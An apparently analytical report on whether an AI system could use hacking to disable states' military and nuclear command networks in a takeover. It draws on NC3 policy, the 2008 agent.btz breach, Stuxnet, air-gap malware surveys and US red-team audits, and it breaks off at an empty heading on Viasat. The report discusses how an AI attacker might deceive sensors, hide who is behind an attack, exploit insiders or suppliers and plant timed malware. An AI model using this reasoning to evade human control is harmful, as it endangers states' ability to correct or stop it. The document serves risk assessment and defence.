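# Military and nuclear command networks as obstacles to an AI takeover by cyberattack

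## What it would mean to disable a state's military response

Governments use military and nuclear command networks to watch for attacks, make decisions and send orders to their armed forces. These networks matter to the study of AI risk because of takeover scenarios, in which AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. Several of these scenarios rely on offensive cyber capability, the ability to break into computer systems and spy on, alter or disrupt them. Could an AI system use hacking alone to stop armed forces from acting against it?

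### Acquiring resources and disabling resistance

Takeover scenarios often conflate two goals. An AI system might seek resources, such as money, computing power and more copies of itself, and it might also seek to remove states' ability to resist. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* includes both. He estimates that if human-level AI arrived around 2036, its developer could use the computing power that trained the first system to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent servers and recruit human allies. Eventually they might infiltrate computers worldwide until they could "disable or control most others' equipment".

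Karnofsky offers this as a sketch, and most of its detail concerns resources. He covers the move from rented servers to disabled armies in a few clauses. He concedes that humans who recognised the threat could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AI systems in his scenario need property that is safe from attack, and whether any property is safe depends on what armed forces can still do.

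A thief of computing power can fail against most targets and still steal a great deal, but an attacker who wants to prevent military action has to stop every force able to act, at about the same time, and for as long as those forces remain a danger. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker had a 90% chance of stopping each of 20 forces, and that the outcomes were independent. The chance of stopping all 20 would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. It would be much higher if the forces shared a weakness. Engineers use the term "common-cause failure" for a single fault that defeats several supposedly independent systems at once, and a plan to disarm states by hacking would probably need one.

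A takeover may not require total success, however. Karnofsky imagines AI systems that build up a headquarters while the scale of the threat stays ambiguous, until governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. The armies would still work, but nobody would order them to attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had argued that hacking, biotechnology and persuasion were each far from certain to complete a takeover. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that a superintelligent system would probably find a better method than any that people can now describe, and that the defensive technology in such a scenario would itself come from AI systems allied with the attacker. The claim about unknown methods is hard to test, but the one about defences is more concrete because it depends on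 who builds and runs the equipment that militaries rely on.

In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reports his team's conclusion that an AI system could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions: it had that objective, gained control of key physical systems such as the means to launch nuclear weapons, persuaded people to help it and hide its actions, and could carry on without human support. Takeover would require less than extinction. An AI system that only had to keep armies away could leave people running the power stations, but it would still need some way to use computers to affect the people and machines that fight.

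### Air gaps, command systems and control

The simplest defence against hacking is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a computer system and outside networks such as the internet. Data can still cross an air gap, usually when a person copies files to a removable device such as a USB drive and carries it to the isolated machine (TechTarget, *air gap (air gapping)*). Definitions differ on whether an air gap also rules out wireless connections. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) quotes a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly" to a standard definition that ruled out only physical connections. The difference matters for armed forces because aircraft in flight and ships at sea have to receive orders wirelessly.

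Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures and equipment that leaders use to receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to nuclear forces. A launch order is an authenticated message directing those forces to use nuclear weapons. The American NC3 system has about 250 components on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It has five official functions, from monitoring threats to managing forces. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe it as a patchwork that grew over decades without a single design. It includes legacy systems, meaning old equipment still in service, which is often analog or runs on obsolete computers.

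NC3 has to meet two conflicting demands: positive control, the assurance that nuclear weapons can always be used when properly ordered, and negative control, the assurance that they can never be used without proper authority. *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (Narang, 2019) follows the political scientist Peter Feaver in calling this the "always/never problem". For example, a lock that requires a code before a warhead will arm strengthens negative control but adds a step that might fail when a leader wants to use the weapon. A 2020 US Strategic Command instruction, examined in Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), quantifies part of this problem by defining the reliability of command procedures as the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to carry it out.

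An attacker who wanted to prevent a nuclear response would have to defeat positive control while leaving negative control intact, and it may be hard to do both. Narang explains that some states design their forces to "fail safe", so that weapons stay unused if orders stop coming, while others let them "fail deadly", so that the people holding the weapons can use them if the leadership is dead or out of contact. Cutting the same kind of communication link could therefore prevent a launch in one country but allow forces in another to fire.

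### Disabling, delaying and deceiving

An attack on a command system can aim to stop it working, slow it down, or make it act on false information. Andrew Futter, who studies nuclear weapons at the University of Leicester, draws similar distinctions in *Hacking The Bomb*, where he asks whether hackers could prevent weapons from working, cause a launch, or trick decision makers into a fatal mistake.

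These differences matter for a radar that watches for missiles. If an attacker switches it off, its operators know they have lost it. They can turn to other sensors, and they may take the loss as a sign of attack. If the radar reports late, its information is accurate but may arrive too late to be useful. Cortino and Murphy note that even the first Soviet intercontinental missiles could reach the United States in less than thirty minutes, so a ten-minute delay would use up more than a third of the time available. If the radar shows false targets, its operators may keep trusting it and recommend a response to an attack that is not happening.

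False targets on a radar could be disastrous for an AI system trying to avoid a military response, because they might provoke one. The AI would gain more from a radar that showed an empty sky during a real attack, although other sensors could expose the deception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US warning system checks for agreement between two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites.

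Deception can also do damage after it is discovered. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US nonprofit, warns that a cyberattack could leave commanders facing false warnings or doubting their ability to control their own forces. Chatham House's *Cybersecurity of Nuclear Weapons* describes the danger of an inadvertent launch based on false data, and adds that decision-makers cannot trust a compromised system. Officers who know that an intruder has altered one system may stop to check all the others. Those checks would slow a response, but the same doubt could equally persuade a frightened government to act while it still can.

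Uncertainty about who is behind an attack can delay a military response even if the attacker never breaks into weapons or radars. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four exercises in which current and former US officials and research analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The players first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had taken over vehicles, drones and parts of the water and power supply, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they wanted to treat the attack as an act of war and prepare for a confrontation around Taiwan. If a rogue AI system was responsible, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks, but they could not do both. Some steps made sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of military command networks and isolating data centres that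 might be compromised.

A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. Many players thought an effective response might by then be nearly impossible. The scenario assumed that the hacking would succeed, so the game is evidence about how officials might decide, but it is little evidence about whether an AI system could carry out such an attack. It also suggests that an attacker could gain time by looking like somebody else.

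### Why nuclear forces get special attention

The designers of nuclear command systems tried to make them work after the worst attack they could imagine. The American system must function during and after an attack on the country itself. According to Cortino and Murphy, the disruptions it has to withstand include the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, attacks on satellites, cyberattacks and deception using AI. Anyone who claims that hacking could stop all military resistance has to explain how it would stop nuclear forces too.

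Nuclear weapons also limit what even a much stronger opponent can force on a state. An enemy with better aircraft, drones and computers still risks destruction if it attacks a state that can be expected to deliver a second strike, meaning nuclear retaliation after an attack. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) apply this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. They observe that the weapons themselves are simple by modern standards and not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that carry launch orders are a more plausible target. Whether AI could end nuclear deterrence by that or some other means is disputed. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, doubts that anyone can be confident deterrence would hold.

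This dependence on orders makes NC3 attractive to an attacker. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* states, as US policy, that the deterrent is only as effective as its command and control network. Narang writes that an adversary who had penetrated or mapped a state's NC3 might be able to neutralise its whole nuclear force in a war.

Trying to disable a state's military response would be dangerous. Jones (2019) concludes in *Counter Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* that denying a country the use of its nuclear forces might limit the damage from a coming strike, but might also provoke unexpected actions from those forces and their political leaders. States that feared such an attack could prepare for it, and Goldstein and Salib suggest that more of them might adopt a dead hand, an arrangement that allows or triggers nuclear retaliation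 after the leadership is destroyed.

Nuclear weapons can deter only some attacks. Goldstein and Salib point out that the American arsenal did not prevent Russia's invasion of Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States and a nuclear threat over it would not have been credible. A government would have similar trouble threatening nuclear war over stolen computing power, especially if the servers were in one of its own cities. Police, engineers and conventional forces would be responsible for stopping the AI long before anyone considered using nuclear weapons.

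### Conventional forces and data centres

Conventional forces are far more numerous than nuclear ones. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and the rest would have to resist by other means. Conventional forces also rely more heavily on networks, which gives a hacker more places to try. The two kinds of force share some systems. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* describes a "staggering number" of non-nuclear military networks, sensors and platforms that feed into the American nuclear system or could connect with it, and an even less clear separation in some other nuclear states. Some American warning radars serve both missile defence and nuclear command. An intrusion meant to hamper conventional forces could therefore look to the victim like the start of an attack on nuclear ones.

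States are also more likely to use conventional weapons against data centres, and one already has. On 1 March 2026 Iranian strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that the attacks forced the sites offline and disrupted services including banking and payments. According to Amazon's account in Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), only two sites, both in the United Arab Emirates, took direct hits, while a drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain. The strikes put two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirates region out of service. Tom’s Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the Uptime Institute considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the very large cloud providers.

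So a state with far weaker forces than the United States can knock out modern data centres, at least those within range of its drones. But three sites are a small part of the world's computing capacity. Stopping an AI system with copies in many countries would take many more strikes, or agreement among governments to switch the machines off. Such a system would have reason to interfere with conventional forces first, and with the communications that governments would need in order to cooperate.

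### Limits of the public record

The best evidence on whether such interference could work would come from red teams, authorised testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses, but governments classify most of their results. In the United States, Congress requires a yearly assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack, and in 2021 it ordered an independent review of the risk that a cyberattack could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. The findings are usually not public, though the Nautilus Institute obtained the Strategic Command instruction on testing through a freedom of information request.

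Other nuclear states publish much less. Narang writes that scholars know little about most countries' NC3 and often infer it from their broader nuclear strategy, as he admits he has done himself. For North Korea, he reports only rumours that it once relied on its mobile phone network to command its nuclear forces. The public record is therefore mainly American, which skews it. American auditors and legislators discuss their country's weaknesses publicly, so the United States may look more vulnerable than states that keep their failures secret. It also has more money and more backup systems than most, so other states may lack its strengths.

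The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of detailed threat modelling, the step-by-step analysis of how harm could come about, among the main gaps in the evidence on loss of control over AI. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) finds only one concrete line of scholarship on catastrophic risk from military AI, on integrating AI into platforms that carry strategic weapons. An AI system trying to disarm every state would also have to deal with the command systems the public knows least about.

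## How military networks are isolated, and how isolation has failed

Armed forces isolate some computers much more strictly than others. A supply office that orders tyres from a private company needs the internet, a headquarters that sends battle plans needs a private network, and a few machines need no network at all. In *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn (2010), then deputy defense secretary, put the American military's total at 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices. An outsider can reach some of those devices more easily than others, depending mostly on which network each device belongs to and what people carry to it.

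### Three degrees of isolation

The American military's everyday network, NIPRNet, provides unclassified email, file transfer and web services to roughly four million users. It connects to the public internet through monitored gateways. Lynn points out that the military needs unclassified networks like this to deploy and resupply its troops, because it has to deal with private suppliers. An intruder might therefore slow an army down by disrupting its deliveries of fuel and spare parts, even without reaching a secret network.

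SIPRNet, the network for information classified as secret, is separate. In their *Joint Statement for the Record*, Pentagon officials Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the US Senate that it works like a classified internet, with its own web pages and search engines. At the time it linked about 2,000 locations and had 400,000 to 500,000 military users. Commanders use it to run operations as well as to look things up. *Network Services (NS)*, an archived fact sheet from the Defense Information Systems Agency, describes it as the Defense Department's largest interoperable command-and-control data network. Another network, JWICS, carries top-secret intelligence to perhaps 200,000 people.

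A network can be closed to the internet and still have as many users as a fair-sized city has residents. This isolation puts a barrier between outsiders and the machines but does much less to separate the machines from one another. Malicious software that gets onto one machine may be able to spread to distant bases without using the internet.

The separation is not always physical, either. Bases on different continents have to communicate over cables, satellites and radio links, and the military relies on encryption to keep outsiders from reading or altering the traffic. Encrypted secret messages can travel over lines that also carry less sensitive ones. Takai and Ferguson describe every SIPRNet connection as physically protected and "cryptographically isolated". Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, wrote that SIPRNet and JWICS had only the thinnest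 of connections to the public internet. These networks are borderline cases under the strict definition of an air gap. Encryption also protects only the link between two computers, so if malware is already running on one of them, its traffic is encrypted too.

A stand-alone computer is air-gapped in the strict sense, so an infection can spread from it only if a person carries it out. But a computer that cannot receive messages is of little use for command. If it stores a war plan, an officer has to take the plan out of the room before other people can act on it. Commanders need to receive warnings and send orders, so no state can run its whole command system on stand-alone machines.

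The US standards agency NIST, in its glossary entry for *logical perimeter*, uses "air gap" in another, less familiar sense, to mean the place where a person with proper authority reviews a system's output before others receive it. This describes working practice rather well, because much of an isolated system's security depends on how carefully somebody checks what goes in and out.

### What still has to cross the gap

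Data crosses the boundary of an isolated network more often than anything else does. Takai and Ferguson say that users have to move files from SIPRNet to weapons platforms and to the networks that the United States shares with allies. For years troops did much of this with removable drives. In November 2008 the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked* reported that officers in Iraq and Afghanistan used flash drives constantly, and that many wore drives loaded with crucial information on lanyards.

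The Pentagon tightened its rules after WikiLeaks began publishing its classified documents in 2010. By March 2011 it had disabled writing to removable media on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines. Those machines kept the ability for operational reasons, under strict controls such as designated kiosks that required two people. Security software reported every permitted write and every forbidden attempt as it happened. These measures mainly addressed theft, since a computer that cannot write to a drive may still be able to read one. The exceptions were probably also numerous, because the network had more than 400,000 users.

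Some organisations use data diodes, devices whose hardware lets data pass in only one direction. A power station can use an outbound diode to report its condition without accepting commands from outside. With an inbound diode, a secret network can receive weather forecasts without sending out its own files, but a malicious file could arrive with the forecasts. Organisations that need traffic in both directions have to rely on filters and human reviewers, who can make mistakes.

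An isolated computer still needs software updates because people keep finding flaws in old software, but each update brings in new code from outside. Operators can delay updates, but that leaves known flaws in place, and installing them quickly means trusting the supplier. A digital signature can confirm that an update came from the supplier and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't protect against an intruder who changed the code before the supplier signed it.

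Lynn warned that someone could insert malicious code into software during its development, or build hidden "kill switches" and "backdoors" into computer chips. He called such tampering almost impossible to detect, and considered the Pentagon's programme to certify chip manufacturers a good start but not a full solution. As evidence of the danger, he noted that the department had already found counterfeit hardware in systems it had bought. This shows that the wrong parts can end up in the department's systems, although most counterfeiters want money rather than control of a weapon.

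Maintenance equipment is a less obvious way into an isolated network. A technician who plugs a laptop or test device into an isolated machine indirectly connects that machine to everything else the device has been plugged into. The usual precautions are to reserve equipment for a single system, scan it before use and control who can borrow it. These precautions take time, and a crew under pressure to get an aircraft flying again has a reason to skip them.

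Finally, people cross the gap every day. Every SIPRNet user needs a secret-level clearance, but vetting half a million people cannot exclude everyone who might later break the rules. WikiLeaks published 400,000 classified logs from the Iraq war in October 2010 alone, and the government charged an Army intelligence analyst over the leaks. An internal study afterwards found that the department had limited ability to notice unusual behaviour on its classified networks. The department began issuing smart cards to 500,000 users so that it could tell who was reading what, but Takai and Ferguson conceded that analysts and planners would still need access to enormous amounts of data. Theft by an insider does much less harm than disabling an army, but an AI system that could persuade or pay one authorised person would start inside most of these safeguards.

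### The 2008 infection of American military networks

In October 2008 an analyst at the National Security Agency (NSA) noticed a strange signal from inside a classified military network, where a program was trying to contact an outside computer for instructions. The program, later known as agent.btz, had infected both SIPRNet and JWICS. Lynn later called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. According to a Pentagon news report, *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, he admitted that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

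The code crossed the gap on a removable drive. Lynn wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put it on a flash drive, which someone inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. Nakashima (2011), in *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, drew on interviews with two dozen officials and other people with knowledge of the operation, and her account is less certain. She reports that one likely explanation was that a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan had used a drive at an internet cafe and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives, many of them infected, but never found the first one.

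They could not establish how long the program had been there either. It had appeared on the military computers of a NATO government in June 2008, four months before the NSA found it on American ones. Within about a day of briefing US leaders, the analysts had designed and tested a way to make the program shut itself down by answering its requests for instructions. Cleaning up took far longer, because technicians had to take computers offline one by one and reformat their drives. The whole effort took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman. General Kevin Chilton, who led US Strategic Command, complained that he had asked how many computers were on the network and could not get an answer in over a month.

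The breach seems to have achieved little as espionage. Officials told Nakashima that they had no evidence that the program ever contacted its controller or delivered a secret document. Shachtman attributes this to the limited internet connection, which would have left the intruders unable to use their access or even know that they had it. The program's attempts to get around this limit also led to its discovery.

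The military's response disrupted its work more than the malware did. In November 2008 it banned removable drives worldwide, and the ban lasted until February 2010. Officers in the field objected because many used the drives to download combat imagery or share reports after a mission. A defence official told the Los Angeles Times that the ban made it harder to share information in the war zones. An intruder trying to slow a military response could benefit from such a reaction even if the malware itself did no damage, though American forces kept fighting two wars throughout the ban.

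The breach took few resources. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The security company Symantec had rated the original a very low risk in 2007. Some of the troops who fought the infection doubted that a foreign government was behind it. Other officials suspected Russian intelligence, which Russia denied, or Russian organised crime. When Shachtman asked why a spy service would launch such a feeble attack, Lynn agreed that it was not the most capable threat and said that this "kind of makes the point". If the doubters were right and nobody had aimed the program at the Pentagon, the breach is arguably more worrying for defenders, because malware reached top-secret computers by accident.

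Isolation protected the secrets in 2008 because stolen data has to be sent out of the network. A program that erased disks would not need to send anything out. It is hard to know from this case how much damage such a program could have done, because the public record does not include the number of infected machines or identify which of them mattered to operations.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, malware aimed at the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, caused physical damage. The plant uses fast-spinning centrifuges to separate the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, though neither has officially confirmed this. Natanz's industrial control systems are a better comparison for weapons and power supplies than for an army's email.

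Stuxnet reached the isolated plant on equipment or removable media that people brought in. It then changed the programs on industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves and motors. The *Stuxnet dossier*, a report by Symantec, describes its two aims as making the controllers work the way the attacker intended and hiding the changes from the people operating the equipment. The plant's engineers could therefore see that machines were failing but not why. Stuxnet combined disabling and deceiving, two of the three aims an attack on a command system can have, and the deception gave the damage time to build up.

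Stuxnet went unrecognised for at least two and a half years. According to *The Stuxnet Virus*, a chapter in an online textbook on industrial control, someone submitted an early version to a virus-scanning service in November 2007, but nobody understood its purpose. A Belarusian antivirus company identified a later version in June 2010, after it had spread to computers outside the plant.

Stuxnet's effect on Iran's programme is less certain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, found that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. These centrifuges broke often, but not usually in such numbers, and the paper identifies Stuxnet as a possible cause. The plant had more than 8,000 centrifuges installed at the time, so even if Stuxnet broke all 1,000, most of the plant survived. Its creators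 may have limited the damage deliberately, since destroying everything at once would have exposed the operation. An attacker who had to stop a military response would need to disable more than one machine in eight.

Stuxnet took far greater resources to build than agent.btz. Symantec's researchers list its many components, including code that exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers and the first known tool for hiding changes on an industrial controller. *To kill a centrifuge*, a 2013 study by the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, describes two separate attacks in the malware. The earlier, more complex one was meant to damage the centrifuges' rotors through excess pressure, and the later, simpler one interfered with the rotors' speed. To explain how the attacks worked, Langner had to combine analysis of the code with intelligence about the plant's design and the enrichment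 process, and Stuxnet's builders must have known at least as much before they started.

Scholars have drawn opposite lessons from this. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argued in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that the difficulty of turning code into a weapon makes attack harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally appreciate. In his view, such weapons slightly increase the advantage that strong states already have over weak ones. Langner, however, thought imitators would not need a state's resources. The two positions are partly compatible. Copying a technique takes less work than inventing it, and an imitator can choose an easier target, but neither helps much against a particular secret installation whose equipment the attacker has never seen. AI could plausibly make the code easier to write, but it is less clear how it would obtain the plant's drawings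 or a set of centrifuges to practise on.

### Malware built for isolated networks

Agent.btz and Stuxnet are the famous cases, but there are others. In *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021), the security company ESET reviewed 15 years of malware built for isolated networks. It counted only toolsets that create a hidden, offline channel between an isolated network and the attacker, and found 17. As SecurityWeek reported, all 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows. Four had emerged in 2020.

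The survey counted 17 pieces of malware aimed at isolated systems in 15 years, or about one a year, which is very few compared with the amount of malware on the internet. SecurityWeek took the four from 2020 as proof of growing interest in isolated systems, though better detection could also explain the increase. The true total is certainly higher, because the survey could include only malware that had been found and made public. Security companies also find most of their samples on ordinary office computers, most of which run Windows. The survey is therefore good evidence about espionage against government offices but weak evidence about the specialised computers inside weapons.

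The best-documented case since then involves a group that researchers call GoldenJackal. Cybersecurity Help's *GoldenJackal APT targets air-gapped systems in latest cyber espionage campaign* reports that the group attacked a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, using USB drives to deliver programs to isolated machines. It later attacked a government organisation in Europe with a new set of tools, some of which collected information while others passed files between systems or sent them out. The security company ESET did not firmly attribute the attacks to any state. It published its findings in October 2024, five years after the first attack, so there may well be more recent intrusions that have not been made public.

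ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) states that breaking into an isolated network takes far more resources than breaking into one on the internet, so only advanced persistent threat (APT) groups have built tools for it so far. These are skilled and well-funded hackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a target for a long time. ESET adds that the purpose is always espionage. Stuxnet is an exception, but the general pattern holds, and it limits what these cases can prove. Many intruders have copied files from isolated networks, but publicly known examples of anyone using that access to break something are extremely rare, either because sabotage is harder or because states prefer to keep spying.

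### What isolation still costs an intruder

An intruder on an internet-connected computer can try something, see what happens and try again within seconds. Isolation removes most of this ability. If a USB drive travelled between an isolated network and an outside computer once a week in each direction, for example, sending a command and getting the result would take about two weeks, so the intruder could do this only about 26 times a year. If the person carrying the drive changed jobs, communication would stop, and the intruder might not find out why.

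In laboratory demonstrations, many of them by a group at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, researchers have gotten data out of isolated computers without a drive or a cable, using faint radio emissions, sound, light and heat. Most of these hidden channels carry between a few bits and a few thousand bits per second, and the slowest carry only a few bits per hour. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte file would take more than two hours to send, though a channel could still leak a password or an encryption key. The receiver usually has to be nearby, and the demonstrations normally require malware to be running on the isolated machine already, so an intruder would first need another way in.

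The lack of feedback matters more for sabotage than for spying. A spy who receives nothing for a month has lost only that time, but an attacker who wants to stop many forces at once has to know that the malware is in place on every one of them and will work. Isolation prevents the attacker from checking this. Malware can be set to activate without a final order, for example on a certain date, but its creators could not then postpone the attack. They also might never learn that a unit had replaced its computers or that a technician had reformatted a disk.

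Attackers may get only one attempt at an isolated network, because they cannot correct mistakes in their malware remotely. Stuxnet's creators built everything needed for the sabotage into the program itself, which was possible because they knew in detail what equipment it would find. A more capable attacker might build malware that can adapt to unexpected conditions, and armed forces that install AI models on their classified networks could be supplying some of that ability themselves.

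An attacker who tampers with a product before delivery doesn't have to cross into the isolated network, but must wait even longer. Lynn complained in 2010 that the Pentagon took an average of 81 months to get a new computer system working after funding it. Someone who altered a component early in that process would have to wait years to use it, and could not control where it ended up or what equipment surrounded it.

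All these approaches depend on someone else, whether a courier who may not know what is on the drive, a technician, an employee or a supplier. An attacker trying to disarm several states at once would need such a person in each one, or a product that they all use. Rival governments have good reason not to buy sensitive equipment from one another, but they do not always have an alternative. Iran used controllers made by the German company Siemens at Natanz, where Stuxnet attacked them, even though the programme there was one of the most closely guarded in the country. It is not publicly known how many of the world's nuclear command systems have parts in common.

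## What tests and wars show about conventional forces

Modern weapons, like the centrifuges at Natanz, depend on software. Software aims missiles, flies aircraft and regulates pilots' oxygen. Most public evidence on how well conventional forces withstand hacking comes from American red teams and a few recent wars in which one side hacked the other.

### The 2018 review of American weapons

The fullest public account of the tests is *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Its staff read reports of cybersecurity tests on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from the NSA, all the military test organisations and nine weapons programmes. GAO found that nearly every major weapon that went through operational testing in those years had flaws an enemy could use to stop it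 from carrying out its mission.

In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens and interfere with their work. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. The testers mostly used simple tools, some free on the internet, and exploited basic mistakes such as unchanged default passwords.

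Operators often failed to notice the testers' attacks. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no effort to hide. One weapon had a working intrusion alarm, but it was always red, so users had learned to ignore it. When testers briefly disabled a system by rebooting it, its operators did not suspect an attack because they were used to unexplained crashes. Operators could mistake an enemy's sabotage for an ordinary fault in the same way.

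Programme offices had also left known flaws in place. One test team found that a programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and used the same flaws to take control again. The programme's officials said they had a solution but blamed a contractor for the failure to put it in place. Slow repairs are sometimes reasonable, because a faulty update to a missile, unlike one to an email system, could be catastrophic. One programme was supposed to install security updates within 21 days of their release, but fully testing an update could take months.

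Some programme officials disputed the results because the testers had received more information and access than a real attacker would have. The testers and the NSA replied that this help made up for their lack of time and money. Most tests lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a determined enemy could spend years on the same weapon. The officials' objection is partly valid for the first break-in, since a foreign attacker would have to discover what the testers were told. It is less valid for what followed, because crews that failed to notice conspicuous testers would probably also miss an attacker who was trying to hide.

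GAO looked mainly at weapons still in development, so their makers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. It named no weapon, and its nine programmes were not a representative sample. It did not examine microchips, industrial control systems or contractors' premises in depth. One test team could not attack through classified networks, and another had to avoid a contractor's corporate network that the weapon relied on. The review therefore cannot give a failure rate for the American arsenal, and it did not cover Russian or Chinese weapons.

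### Newer tests of units and networks

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) runs a programme that stages cyberattacks on American forces during their exercises. It tests working headquarters and networks, so its results are not directly comparable with GAO's. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), the programme supported more than 70 events in the year to September 2025 and did some work at all the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in a region or for a particular function.

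Red teams were finding it harder to get into networks and stay there, which is the main good news for defenders. DOT&E had earlier reported that commands almost always did better when testers returned. But in its report for 2022, DOT&E said that persistent shortages of people and resources limited its ability to imitate a hostile state, and in its newest report it still calls for better resources for red teams. American defences have probably improved since 2018, though some of the testers' difficulty may come from their own shortages. Progress in buying secure weapons was also uneven. When GAO returned to the subject in 2021, it found that three of the five programmes whose contracts it examined had signed them without any cybersecurity requirements.

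DOT&E warns that links between systems and networks magnify the risk from a local flaw, and that cloud computing has concentrated risks from several missions on shared infrastructure. Its red teams also used access gained through commands around the world to prepare attacks in other regions. Such connections could lead to a common-cause failure, but DOT&E does not report that any team disabled several commands at once.

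Testers still found problems with detection, including gaps in how ships reported cyber incidents, how the services shared intelligence about them, and how operators of highly classified networks raised the alarm. Navy ships reported more incidents when they had a specialist defence team on board and a plan prepared in advance. This suggests training and staffing can fix some of the problems GAO described without a new generation of weapons.

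Nobody outside the government can tell from these exercises whether a full attack would have stopped an American force. Commanders allowed only controlled, low-impact disruption to avoid ruining the training, and the detailed results went to the network owners in classified form. In its separate evaluations of 26 systems, DOT&E judged the testing adequate for 16, partly adequate for 6 and inadequate for 4. One limitation it listed was that testers were not allowed to attack some networks.

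### From one weapon to an army

Disabling an army is much harder than taking control of one weapon in a test, partly because some attacks require somebody to be physically present. GAO describes a system that kept out remote attackers but not insiders or "near-siders", people without permission to use a system who can get physically close to it, such as visitors touring a warship. In the year to September 2025, DOT&E sent teams on nine missions to enter military facilities, and at several they found weaknesses that gave access to computer networks. These methods evidently work, but each mission needs people on site. Repeating it at hundreds of bases would be slow, and the first arrests would alert the other bases.

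Armies also contain many kinds of equipment. GAO stresses that each of its examples came from a single weapon system and does not apply to all of them. Even two units with the same vehicle may run different versions of its software. But many weapons use the same commercial and open-source programs, so they can share flaws. A hacker who found a flaw common to one type of aircraft might ground the whole fleet. Concerns about a mechanical part led the American military to ground all its V-22 Ospreys for three months after a fatal crash in November 2023. This inconvenienced the units that relied on the Osprey, but the rest of the armed forces kept operating.

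When a computer fails, crews can often fall back on older methods such as voice radio, field telephones, paper maps and messengers. An air defence battery that loses its link to headquarters can usually still search the sky with its own radar, although it gets less warning. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, about a decade after dropping it, partly out of concern about cyberattacks on satellite navigation. In 2019 the US Navy decided to replace touchscreen throttles with mechanical ones on its destroyers, after an investigation into a fatal collision found that the controls had confused the crew. Mechanical throttles also leave an intruder less to interfere with.

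An army that lost its computers would fight worse, and perhaps much worse against a modern opponent. Voice radio carries far less information than a data network, and an enemy can jam it or listen in. A headquarters that tracks its units on paper will make decisions more slowly and control fewer units. Some weapons have no useful manual mode, including guided missiles and aircraft whose software uses the pilot's inputs to move parts of the wings and tail. GAO points out that an office worker can shut down a computer and restart it, which is much harder to do with an aircraft in flight. The army would still have people with rifles, artillery and vehicles, which might be enough to occupy a data centre or cut its power lines.

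Since 2015 the Pentagon has required major new weapons to keep their critical functions working in a "degraded cyber environment". Practice also helps, and DOT&E's exercises let troops rehearse missions without some of their usual systems. It is hard to judge how well these preparations would work in a war against a strong opponent, but several recent conflicts show the effects of smaller disruptions.

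### Viasat and the invasion of Ukraine

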